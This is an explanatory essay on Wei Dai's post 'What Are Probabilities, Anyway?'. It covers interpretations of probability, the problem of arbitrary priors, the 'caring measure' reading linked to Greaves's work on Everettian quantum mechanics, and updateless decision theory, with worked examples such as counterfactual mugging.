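# Wei Dai's "What Are Probabilities, Anyway?" and probability as a measure of care

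## The four interpretations Wei Dai listed

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* is a short post by Wei Dai on LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. Dai writes cryptographic software, and in 1998 he proposed b-money, a digital cash scheme that the bitcoin white paper cites. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 11 December 2009, a day after a more technical post in which Dai treated probabilities as weights on possible worlds. Here he asks what those weights mean and gives four answers, all of which he had considered or held at some time. He finds problems with each but leans toward the strangest, on which the weight of a world measures how much one cares about it.

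Most mathematicians work with the rules that Andrei Kolmogorov set down in 1933: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities total 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, these rules put almost no limits on which numbers to start from. The entry sorts the usual accounts under three concepts (how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of things such as radium atoms) and does not include concern for what happens.

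### Worlds and weights

Dai uses "possible world" and "world-history" to mean one complete way that everything could be, from beginning to end. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009), a technical post he published the day before, he gives every world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the weights of the worlds in which it happens. A reasoner's prior is the set of weights they start with, before observing anything.

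Suppose there are only four worlds, and someone has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is by that person's own standards.

| World | Prior weight | Weight after seeing a clear morning | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning, dry day | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7 | 10 |
| Clear morning, rain later | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 | 0 |
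| Cloudy morning, dry day | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Cloudy morning, rain later | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all worlds, of the world's weight times the utility that the act yields there. Under the prior weights, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and carrying it has 7, so carrying it is better. Then the agent looks out of the window and sees a clear sky. Bayesian updating drops the worlds that the observation rules out and rescales the weights of the rest in proportion so that they add up to 1. The weights of the two clear-morning worlds go from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 8, compared with 7 for carrying it.

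The arithmetic is the same whatever the 0.4 in the first row measures, so people can use probabilities for a lifetime without deciding what a probability is.

### Four readings of the same number

In the interpretation Dai calls mainstream, which he had used himself the day before, only one possible world is real and nobody knows for sure which. The 0.4 is then a degree of belief that the clear, dry world is the real one. Dai objects that the choice of which world gets to be real seems arbitrary, and that we would have to be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. He also objects that we know nothing about the process that makes one world real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights. The point about luck is the easiest to resist, since nobody could be around to notice a lifeless world, but this only explains why observers always see life around them, not why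 a world with observers in it became the real one.

If instead all possible worlds are real, nothing has to pick one out, and the first two objections no longer apply. I am uncertain only about my own position, like someone who has the complete map but doesn't know where on it he stands. The 0.4 is now my degree of belief that *I am in* the clear, dry world. Dai objects that, before I have observed anything, I have no reason to think I am more likely to be in one world than in another, yet the weights cannot all be equal. His technical post also avoided a further difficulty by assuming that every world contains the same number of observers, each with perfect memory and a serial number. Without that assumption, some worlds contain nobody and others may contain many people with exactly my experiences, so the question "which one am I in?" is no longer simple.

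On the next interpretation, some worlds are more real than others, and the weight measures how real each one is. People who hold this view call the quantity "measure" or "reality fluid". The 0.4 would be a fact about the clear, dry world even if no one had an opinion about it. In the comments, Dai admitted that he wasn't sure what "more real" means either, but he suggested imagining infinitely many computers, each running on a random string of bits. A world that a short program can produce would appear on more of them than a world that needs a long one, and in that sense there is more of it. Almost the same objections apply here as to the mainstream interpretation. It seems arbitrary which worlds get more reality fluid, and before observing anything we have no information about the process that distributes it.

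The last reading keeps all the worlds real but drops the fluid, so no world is more real than another. The weights measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each world, rather than what the agent believes. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 mean that the agent cares four times as much about the clear, dry world as about the one where a clear morning turns to rain. Such weights can be called a caring measure, though Dai does not use the term. To make sense of the idea, he points out that decision theory multiplies probabilities by utilities anyway.

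That reminder matters because obeying Kolmogorov's rules is not enough to make something a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that suitably scaled masses, lengths and volumes obey them too, but nobody considers these probabilities because they do not play the right role in our thinking. The caring reading has to be justified by the role that weights play in decisions. It needs more explanation to account for other roles of probability, such as the link between a coin's probability of heads and how often it lands heads.

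One commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suspected that the four interpretations differ only in what "real" means. The commenter suggested that it could mean "belonging to the world I'm in", "possible", "likely" or "important to me", and that choosing a suitable meaning for each interpretation would make all four equivalent. Another asked why anyone needs an interpretation if it doesn't change how people act. Dai answered that the interpretations suggest different ways of looking for the right prior and different approaches to decision theory. His answer seems right as far as it goes. Someone who thinks the weights describe a hidden fact will look for evidence about that fact, while someone who thinks they express concern will examine their own values, though the two may still make the same everyday decisions.

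### Why every prior looks arbitrary

Dai thinks that one problem runs through the whole list, and that it is arbitrariness. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A prior holds the weights that a reasoner has before observing anything, so it must express total ignorance.
2. Anyone who looks at a definite prior can infer some information from it.
3. Total ignorance contains no information. So no definite prior expresses it.

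The umbrella table illustrates the second step. Its prior weights already associate cloudy mornings with rain. If the agent had observed nothing, where did that association come from?

The universal distribution is the most serious attempt to avoid this. It treats the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, given random bits as input. The chance that random bits spell out a particular program of *n* bits is 1 in 2ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight, and worlds with short programs get most of it. This turns a taste for simple explanations into numbers, but not neutrally, because there are many universal machines and a program that is short on one may be long on another. The distribution therefore contains information about which machine somebody chose, and Dai asks where that information came from.

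Defenders of the universal distribution usually answer that any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program of some fixed length. If the translation takes *c* bits, switching machines can cut a world's weight by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ, and enough evidence will outweigh any fixed factor. This does not satisfy David Matolcsi (2026), who responds in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the first post of a sequence that builds partly on Dai's work. He points out that some convoluted universal machine has Bigfoot built into its programming language, so "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot standing in the next room right now" is a very short program on that machine. Matolcsi has to decide today whether to open the door, and his evidence is limited. If a friend puts the chance of Bigfoot at 50 per cent, he wants a better answer than admitting that the friend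 is right on some machine.

The example is a bigger problem for the standard answer than it looks. If the odd machine makes the Bigfoot program 30 bits shorter than an ordinary machine would, it multiplies the program's weight by about a billion. Matolcsi's past observations of empty rooms don't reduce that weight, because a hypothesis about Bigfoot in *this* room at *this* moment is consistent with all of them. The two machines' predictions will eventually agree, but only after he has opened the door.

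Besides a particular machine, the universal distribution assumes that the world is computable. Matolcsi recalls an older thought experiment of Dai's, in which a trustworthy alien civilisation announces that it owns a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs. A reasoner who gives weight only to worlds that a computer could produce must therefore assign exactly zero probability to the aliens' claim, which is a very strong commitment to make before observing anything.

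One could instead reject the first step and deny that anybody starts from total ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about older theories, noting that people always have some evidence about coins from experience, other people's reports and physics. Dai considers the strongest form of this objection, that evolution has built useful information into our genes, so even a newborn does not start from nothing. He answers that we can trust such an inborn prior only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating. In that case our prior is roughly the result of evolution updating on a long run of observations, and its starting point, at the beginning of life more than three billion years ago, must again represent total ignorance.

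The strength of this answer depends on what "trust" means. Dai assumes that a starting point deserves trust only if it came from an earlier one by updating. A thorough subjectivist would say that one has to start somewhere, so a starting point doesn't need to come from an earlier one. But a subjectivist who says this accepts that the prior is arbitrary, which is already partway to the caring reading.

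### Could all worlds simply get the same weight?

An early comment on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggested that if we know nothing, we should weight every world equally, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The commenter pointed out that we already do this when we put the chance of two heads in two tosses at 25 per cent, giving each of the four outcomes equal weight. He argued that the principle also covers a biased coin, because "heads" and "tails" are unnatural categories that group together many small events, such as collisions with air molecules. If the coin lands heads two times in three, then two thirds of those equally weighted events lead to heads. The same reasoning applies to Bigfoot. If we give every arrangement of atoms the same weight and rule out those that conflict with what we have seen, few of the remaining arrangements will contain Bigfoot.

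Even with finitely many worlds, a reasoner who weights them all equally never learns from experience. Suppose we know nothing about a coin and put equal weight on all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. If the first nine tosses are heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails. They have equal weight, so the chance of a tenth head is still one half. It would still be one half after a million heads. Such a reasoner would consider Bigfoot unlikely to be in the next room, but only because few arrangements of atoms make a Bigfoot. Few make a floor either, so the reasoner would also consider a floor unlikely. We could restrict the worlds to those that obey the laws of physics, but we know those laws from observation, and the prior has to be set before we observe anything.

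The commenter had argued that the number of arrangements is finite because space and time are granular. Dai himself replied that we cannot be sure our world is finite even now, let alone before we have observed anything. Suppose, then, that there is one possible world for each integer. Giving every world the same weight cannot make the total come to 1. If the weight is positive, however small, some finite number of worlds already add up to more than 1. At one in a million each, for example, a million and one worlds are too many. If the weight is zero, the total is zero.

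The second half of that proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add even over an infinite list of mutually exclusive events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the rule is controversial, and that Kolmogorov himself called his restriction to it arbitrary. Without it, every single world can have weight zero while the whole collection has weight 1. But then an event's probability is no longer the sum of the weights of its worlds, which was Dai's definition, and giving single worlds equal weight no longer fixes the probability of anything interesting. For example, the even-numbered worlds make up half of the total if the worlds are counted in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but a third if each even world is listed after two odd ones. Using these proportions as probabilities therefore requires choosing an order instead of a prior.

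Another commenter proposed using larger infinities and calculus, as statisticians do when they spread probability evenly over a line segment. Dai agreed that an even spread is possible over a finite set or an interval of the real numbers, though not over all the integers or all the reals. But a commenter called Pengvado noted that a set alone does not determine an even spread. That also requires a metric, a rule for how far apart any two points are, and different metrics give different answers. Suppose that each world corresponds to a number *x* between 0 and 1. An even spread over *x* gives the worlds with *x* below one half a total weight of one half. If the same worlds are labelled by *y* = *x*², they have *y* below one quarter, so an even spread over *y* gives them a total weight of only one quarter. Points on a ruler have an obvious metric, but nobody has suggested a metric for ways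 that everything could be that does not need its own defence.

### Which way Dai leans

Dai writes that these considerations lead him "to lean toward the last interpretation", because it is the most tolerant of the arbitrariness that remains. It places that arbitrariness in values instead of beliefs. A belief about which world is real should have support from outside the believer, and it is a bad belief without any. Values may be different, and Dai suggests that perhaps he is "allowed" to have arbitrary ones.

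His second reason is that the caring interpretation fits his own updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the response to each observation that is best by its original weights, without updating them. Dai had introduced UDT four months earlier with puzzles in which ordinary updating goes wrong. Here he claims that the trouble with priors gives some reason to read the weights as care, even without those puzzles.

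Dai compares four interpretations and prefers the one least affected by a defect they share, which falls short of proving that probabilities are degrees of caring. He also acknowledges that the caring interpretation can be seen as moving another hard problem into the category of "values", where it may never be solved. Treating the choice of prior as an ethical question doesn't help anyone who hoped philosophy would supply the right one.

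LessWrong users have not settled the question since. In *What does probability really mean* (2022), a reader of Dai's post asked whether the forum had reached a consensus, and had the impression that many people preferred to treat probability as a "measure of caring". Some replied that probability exists only in the mind, others that it can exist in both the mind and the world, or that it is just a tool for predicting experiences. Dai himself listed probability theory first among the philosophical problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of difficulties he had spent years trying to get other people to see. When a commenter asked whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, had made progress on these problems, he replied that not much came to mind. He evidently still regards the question as open, though he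 does not say in the list whether he still leans the way he did in 2009.

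## What it means to weight worlds by how much one cares

The caring interpretation relies on Dai's point in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* that decision theory multiplies probabilities by utilities. Since only the product affects a decision, multiplying a world's probability by some factor and dividing its utility by the same factor doesn't change what the agent does.

To put this exactly, let *p*(*w*) be the weight of world *w*, and *u*(*a*, *w*) the utility that act *a* yields there. Pick any positive number *c*(*w*) for each world, multiply the weight by it and divide the utilities by it:

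*p′*(*w*) = *c*(*w*)*p*(*w*)/*Z* and *u′*(*a*, *w*) = *u*(*a*, *w*)/*c*(*w*)

Here *Z* is the sum of *c*(*w*)*p*(*w*) over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1. The factor *c*(*w*) cancels in each product of weight and utility, so the new expected utility of every act is the old one divided by *Z*. The ranking of acts stays the same because *Z* is positive and the same for all of them.

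Suppose act X yields 4 in world A and nothing in world B, while act Y yields nothing in A and 3 in B. Each world starts with a weight of one half. If *c* = 3 for A and *c* = 1 for B, then *Z* = 2.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | X's yield in A | Y's yield in B | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| After | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4/3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

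X has the higher expected utility both times. Someone who watches the agent choose X cannot tell which row describes her. Watching more choices won't help, because the result holds for every act. The rescaling can also be as extreme as one likes. With *c* = 1.98 for A and 0.02 for B, the weights become 0.99 and 0.01, Y's yield in B becomes 150, and the expected utilities are again 2 and 1.5. Any prior can replace any other that gives positive weight to the same worlds, provided the utilities change to match.

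So a person's behaviour can neither refute the claim that their weights are degrees of care nor support it over the mainstream reading. The result also means that the amount someone cares about a world is undefined until someone settles how to compare utilities between worlds. Caring three times as much about world A leads to the same choices as thinking that everything in A matters three times as much.

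### Prizes that are worth the same everywhere

Decision theorists usually settle it by assuming that a given prize is worth the same in every world. The standard theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and Hilary Greaves (2003) summarizes it in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Savage separates states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from consequences, which the agent values. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Someone who would rather receive ten dollars if it rains than ten dollars if it stays dry considers rain more probable. If her preferences also meet some further conditions (for example, if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third), they determine exactly one set of probabilities, and they determine her utilities apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

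We can infer her belief from her bet only if ten dollars is worth as much to her if it rains as if it stays dry. The economist Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage. His example was a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss with the same payoff, even if he thinks her chance of surviving is one half, because the money would mean little to him without her.

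Suppose the prize is worth 10 to him if she lives and 2 if she dies. The bet on her survival has an expected utility of 5, and the bet on the coin only 3. He would like a lottery for the prize as much as the bet on his wife only if it gave him a 5/6 chance of winning. An observer who assumes that the prize has a constant value will conclude that he is five-sixths confident of her survival, when he is only half confident. Economists call utilities like his state-dependent. They are an example of the rescaling, with *c* five times as large for the state in which she lives.

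One repair is to count the wife's survival as part of the consequence, so that "the money, with her alive" and "the money, without her" are different prizes. But Savage's method compares prizes by moving them between states, so the man would then have to rank an act that gives him a living wife in the state where the operation kills her.

The difficulty is much worse for Dai's possible worlds, because a world-history already includes everything that anybody could value. Ten dollars, for example, would be worth nothing in a world with no money or no people. Hardly any prize could keep the same value across all the possible worlds, so Savage's way of separating belief from value is of little use there.

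An alternative is to include the consequences in the states. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) do this and show that if a person's ranking of sets of such states satisfies certain axioms, a probability and a utility can represent it. They compare some of their axioms with those of the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which guarantee that a ratio of two measures, *V*/*P*, represents the ranking. One can think of *P* as the total weight of a set of worlds and *V* as the total of weight times utility, so *V*/*P* is the expected utility of being somewhere in that set.

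A commenter on Dai's post thought his idea was close to *Representing Preference by Probability Measures* (2009), a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov. Nesov had noticed that one can mix probability and utility in different ways and still express the same preferences. Suppose a set of worlds has expected utility *r*, given by the ratio *V*/*P*. Replacing *P* by *P* + *kV*, for some positive number *k*, changes the expected utility to *r*/(1 + *kr*). This still rises with *r* as long as 1 + *kr* stays positive, so the probabilities change but the ranking doesn't. For example, if two worlds have weights of 1/2 each and utilities of 1 and 0, setting *k* = 2 and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4 and utilities of 2/3 and 0. The expected utility of the pair is still 0.5, between the utilities of the two worlds.

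This leaves less freedom than in the table, where we could pick a separate *c* for every world. Here we can pick only one number, *k*, besides the zero and unit of utility. How well an agent's preferences separate its beliefs from its values therefore depends on what sort of preferences we assume it has, but they don't separate the two completely in either approach.

### How to tell whether someone cares about a world

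An early commenter on Dai's post asked what it means, in terms of care, for a coin to have a probability of 0.5 of landing heads. Another answered that you care equally about your selves who see heads and your selves who see tails. If you didn't care what happened to you after heads, the commenter said, you would assign probability 1 to tails and bet accordingly. A third found this bizarre, arguing that caring about living until tomorrow doesn't normally mean assigning zero probability to dying, and that if it did, it would make people step in front of buses.

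The bus objection depends on confusing the weight of a world with the utility of what happens there. Suppose a bus's brakes work in one world and fail in another. A person who wants to live assigns a very low utility to stepping in front of the bus in the world where they fail, and as long as that world has some weight, she stays on the pavement. She would step out without fear only if she gave that world no weight, which would mean she did not care what happened to her there.

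The person who had asked for the translation then raised a better problem. An altruist might go on caring about the heads worlds after seeing the coin land tails. She would still be practically certain of tails, so what could that certainty consist of, if not care? The commenter's own suggestion was that a probability reflects influence as well as care. The arithmetic supports this. Only differences between acts matter to a choice, and nothing that the altruist does after seeing tails makes any difference in a heads world. Its utility is the same for every act open to her, so it drops out of the comparison however much she cares about it. (The exceptions are puzzles in which somebody in the heads world has predicted what she would do after tails.)

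A LessWrong user proposed a behavioural test of caring in the discussion of *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a post about ideas its author developed with Paul Christiano, building on earlier ones of Dai's. You care about a hypothetical situation if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to stop your loved ones from dying in it. Most people would pay a penny to protect their families in case some digit of pi that nobody has calculated is even, and another penny in case it is odd. They would do so knowing that one of those cases is contradictory, not just unreal.

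The test cannot distinguish care from belief, because someone who thinks the digit has an even chance of being odd would pay the same two pennies. The other party to the discussion concluded that both ways of talking lead to the same decisions. However, the example doesn't fit neatly within Dai's interpretation. He gave weights to all *possible* worlds and called them all real, but a world where an even digit of pi is odd is impossible. An agent could still assign that world a weight that measures care, but it is hard to see what a weight that measures its reality would mean.

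The workshop post uses such weights in a decision procedure that cares about a range of mathematical theories, some of them possibly inconsistent, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the statement that the billionth digit of pi is even. The problem is that a program that cares equally about the "even" theory and the "odd" theory will accept a straight bet on the digit when it could have worked out the answer first. The post's solution, taken from Dai, is to have the program choose what code to run next instead of choosing an answer directly, so that "calculate the digit, then decide" becomes one of its options.

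Probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Care may not work that way, since parents don't usually love their first child less when the second arrives. This question came up in a LessWrong discussion about agents that are unsure of their own values. One participant imagined an agent that considers both worlds where eating meat is wrong and worlds where it is fine. Its vegetarian values might apply only in the first kind of world, or they might be "nosy" and apply in both. The participant found it plausible that nosiness balances out as probability does, because any caring measure placed on other worlds reduces what is left for one's own. Another participant thought nosy values were irrational, because someone who has learned that cows feel nothing has no reason to keep objecting on behalf of cows that might have felt something. He preferred to consider two ordinary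 worlds, without nosy values, and evidence about which one you are in.

Part of this balancing happens only because the weights must sum to one. If an agent gives worlds A and B half the weight each and then comes to care just as much about a third world, C, each gets a third. The ratio of A to B stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices as before when only those two are affected. It has to trade A off against C only when an act would help one at the other's expense, as the parents must when they have one free evening and two school plays to attend.

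### Greaves's caring measure

The term "caring measure" is older than Dai's post. The philosopher Greaves used it in her 2003 paper on a problem in quantum mechanics, and another philosopher, Huw Price, credits it to her in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008).

According to the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs. The world divides into branches, and in each one a successor of the experimenter sees a different result. Each branch also has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the branch's weight. Textbooks use the Born rule, which treats that weight as the probability of the result. But if every result is certain to occur, it is unclear what it means for one of them to have a probability of 0.7.

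David Wallace's *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2003) distinguishes two ways of thinking about this, which resemble Dai's second and fourth interpretations. Wallace prefers the view that the experimenter should feel uncertain about which of her successors she will become. Greaves defends the other view. Her experimenter, Alice, knows that one later Alice will see "up" and another will see "down", and that each will be related to her just as anyone's future self is to them. There is no further fact for her to be uncertain about, but she can still ask how much she cares about each successor.

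In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives can sign a form before a measurement. If she signs, her successor in the "up" branch will be force-fed olives and her successor in the "down" branch will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither eats anything. Say chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If she gives 0.7 of her care to the "down" branch and 0.3 to the "up" branch, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she signs. She is not taking a risk, because she knows that both outcomes will happen.

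One of Dai's commenters worried that, on the caring interpretation, the fact that coins have landed heads about half the time would no longer mean anything. Greaves had faced the same worry, since every sequence of results occurs in some branch, and she answered it with an argument about bets. Someone who gives a branch a share *p* of her care will pay up to *p* for a ticket that is worth 1 there, just as if she believed in that result with probability *p*. If seeing the result then changes her confidence in a theory other than by Bayesian updating, a bookmaker can sell her a series of bets that loses money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument does not work against a person who refuses to change her mind at all, and she offers the link between care and evidence as a conjecture.

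Unlike Dai, she has a physical quantity for care to follow. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent who knows the physics must weight branches by squared amplitude, and Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, made the argument rigorous. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weight, and an agent can choose between a prize for "up" and the same prize for "down". In both cases, the record of which result earned the prize is then erased, which should not bother an agent who cares only about prizes. The two options now leave everything in the same physical state, so the agent must be indifferent between them. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the heavier branch can be split into two equal ones with the same prize in each, which gives three equal branches, two of them with the heavier branch's original prize.

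Greaves thinks the Born rule is right but that Deutsch's proof does not compel anyone to accept it. Deutsch assumes that it makes no difference how an experimenter carries out a given measurement. Someone who wants to care equally about every branch will disagree, because some methods produce more branches than others. Greaves's own objection to equal care is that there is no fact about how many branches there are, since the number depends on how finely one divides them. She sees no other sensible alternative, so she accepts care in proportion to squared amplitude as more or less a basic principle of rationality.

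Dai's worlds are separate histories, and no law of physics covers all of them or gives each one a weight. An agent could care more about simple worlds, but only by choice. The agent also has less reason to care about other worlds than Greaves's experimenter has to care about people who will remember being her, because a world with different physics may contain nobody who has any connection with the agent.

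### Why should a real person count for less?

Price objects to caring measures with a story about a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will end up with no legs. He accepts, then learns that they will really copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price finds the second offer much worse, even if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. We ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist, but in a branching world he does exist, and Price asks what would make it rational to discount his pain.

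Price also doubts that an agent should add up weighted benefits at all. A parent could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it worse because it is unfair. Someone who sees branches as a group of people to provide for might reason the same way.

Wallace, who names Price among the critics he is answering, requires an agent to agree with its future selves. If the successor in every branch will prefer one course of action, the agent must prefer it now. This requirement counts against fairness in Price's example. If seven branches each receive $1,000 and the successors in six of them are then offered another $100, all six would take it and the seventh would lose nothing, but an agent who values equality would want to stop them. Wallace grants that people sometimes have such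 conflicts with themselves, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order more wine. But branching never stops, and he argues that an agent permanently in conflict with its successors could not act at all.

But the successors might also value equality and turn the money down. Wallace rules this out with another premise, that an agent's preferences depend only on the state of its own branch. This premise is very nearly the point in dispute, because Price's agents care about the whole collection of branches. The reply therefore works only against people whose successors will stop caring about the other branches.

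It helps Dai even less, since his worlds do not keep splitting off from one another. Asked why the legless man in a low-weight world should count for less, Dai's agent can only answer that it cares less about that world. Price ends by complaining that the Everett view moves its decision rule "into the realm of 'mere preference'", but Dai's view treats the weights as preferences from the start.

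## How updateless decision theory uses the weights

Before Dai suggested reading probabilities as care, he had designed an agent whose weights on worlds were part of its preferences. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) sets out the design, which later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program, S, that knows its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensor data, and must return an output Y. Dai then asks what would change if S returned a different output.

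The most immediate effect of S returning Y on input X is mathematical. Any larger program that runs S on X will receive Y, and what it does next may depend on this. The same is true of a larger program that contains different code with the same outputs as S. Dai treats each possible world as such a larger program, with the agent as one small part, so the agent affects a world by determining what that part returns. One output can affect several worlds at once.

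The agent decides in four steps:

1. Its programmers give it a list of world-programs that it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.
2. They also give it a utility function U, which assigns a number to every combination of histories (E₁, E₂, E₃, …). Here E₁ is one way that P₁ could run, E₂ is one way that P₂ could run, and so on.
3. When the agent receives the input X, it takes each possible output in turn and estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if it returned that output.
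4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai admits that nobody knows how the estimates in step 3 should work, and he assumes that the agent has some "mathematical intuition" to supply them. The probabilities in that step measure the agent's uncertainty about mathematics rather than its degrees of care, since a perfect reasoner could work out how every program runs. The caring interpretation therefore doesn't cover these probabilities, unless the agent also spreads its care over contradictory mathematical theories, as in the MIRI workshop post.

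So far there are no weights on worlds. They appear only if the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. In that case, Dai says, a probability distribution over the programs and a separate utility function for each program can represent them:

U(E₁, E₂, …) = *p*₁*u*₁(E₁) + *p*₂*u*₂(E₂) + …

The numbers *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the caring measure, though the rescaling result means that other weights with matching utilities would work equally well. Price's parent, who wants the children to inherit equal amounts, doesn't fit this formula, because the value of giving one child another $100 depends on what the others get. An agent with the same attitude to worlds could still follow the four steps, but it would have a utility function over all the worlds together and no weight for each one.

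The original design has a flaw that Dai later repaired. Suppose two copies of the agent wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each must say "A" or "B", and they win a prize only if their answers differ. Under the original design, each copy chooses only its own answer, so it has to guess what the same code will return in the other room. In the repaired version, the agent first chooses the best complete table of inputs and outputs, such as "A in room 1, B in room 2", and then looks up its own entry. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister) states this version formally.

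### Paying after losing the toss

Nesov's counterfactual mugging puzzle illustrates what it means not to update. Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting decisions, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. After tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent starts with $100 and knows all of this.

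| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

These figures assume that Omega never errs. When an agent that updates sees heads, it gives the tails world no weight and compares having $0 if it pays with having $100 if it refuses, so it refuses. Omega can predict this, so the agent ends up with $100 whichever way the coin lands. An updateless agent that sees heads still gives each world a weight of one half, so it pays.

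Paying can be worthwhile even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. It costs $100 in one world and raises the chance of receiving $10,000 in another world of equal weight. The agent should therefore pay if doing so makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment. A predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does, is accurate enough.

On the mainstream interpretation, paying is hard to defend once the coin has landed heads, because the agent is giving up $100 for the sake of a tails world that doesn't exist. On the caring interpretation, the tails world is just as real and matters just as much to the agent, which gives up $100 here so that its counterpart there can have $10,000. Seeing heads shows the agent which world it is in, but that alone is no reason to stop caring about the other one. The agent will pay even if it cares less about the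 tails world, as long as that world has more than a hundredth of the heads world's weight. If the prize were only $101, it would refuse if it cared 1 per cent less about the tails world than about the heads world.

But someone who believes in only one real world can also want an agent that pays. Before the toss, a programmer who will share in the agent's winnings expects to make more money from an agent that pays than from one that refuses. One LessWrong user suggested thinking of the finished agent as a strict follower of duty that cares only about this world and does whatever scores best on a formula its programmer fixed in advance, even if it loses money. UDT works without the caring interpretation, though that interpretation gives the agent a more natural motive.

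### Why updating usually gives the same answer

Few decisions involve anything like Omega. In the earlier umbrella example, what the person does when she sees a clear sky makes no difference in the two cloudy worlds. Those worlds add the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so she can leave them out. In the clear worlds, leaving the umbrella at home contributes 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 4, and carrying it contributes 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. Bayesian updating gave 8 and 7, which are the same numbers divided by 0.5. She reaches the same decision without setting any weight to zero or rescaling the rest.

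In general, the agent can ignore a world where it never receives its current input and nothing depends on its output for that input. Counterfactual mugging fails the second condition. In the tails world, the agent never sees heads, but Omega's prediction depends on what the agent would do if it saw heads.

Dai tests the idea on an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and earns a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true proportion. The worlds are the possible orders of the balls, all weighted equally. After one red ball, the agent's answer affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in four ninths of those, so the best answer is 4/9. After a second red ball, the best answer is 3/8. A Bayesian who updated after every draw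 would give the same answers.

When a commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked about the altruist who sees tails but still cares about the heads worlds, Dai referred him to UDT. In UDT, her near-certainty of tails means that, among the worlds where her response to seeing tails makes a difference, nearly all the weight is on worlds where the coin landed tails. She will bet on tails at almost any odds, because she would lose only in worlds where she mistook heads for tails.

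The altruist also expects to see tails when she looks again, so one might object that her certainty is more than betting. David Matolcsi would say that expecting something is itself a bet. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he describes anticipating an event as spending time on its consequences, time that is wasted if the event does not happen. Being surprised means having planned for something else. On this account, the altruist plans for a world with tails because plans made after seeing tails are useless in a world without them.

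### Caring only about worlds where one exists

One could try to keep updating within the caring interpretation by treating it as a change in what the agent cares about. On this view, known as pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, an agent that makes an observation assigns zero utility to every world in which no conscious version of itself makes that observation, though it does not conclude that those worlds are impossible. If its choice cannot affect which worlds it exists in, it makes exactly the same choices as it would by updating.

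Pseudo-Bayesian reasoning can go wrong when an agent's choice affects where it exists. Suppose humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal prior weight. Omega wakes you and may hand you a button that costs you a dollar to press. It does so if humanity has flourished and it predicts that you will press, or if humanity has died out and it predicts that you will not. Say a flourishing world is worth a million, an extinct one nothing and a dollar 1. If you would press, you will hold the button only in the flourishing world, so the pseudo-Bayesian value of pressing is 0.5 × 999,999. If you would not, you will hold it only in the extinct world, so the value of not pressing is zero. You therefore press, even though humanity's fate was settled before you woke up and pressing only costs you a dollar. An updateless agent doesn't press, because it also counts the flourishing world where it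 has no button.

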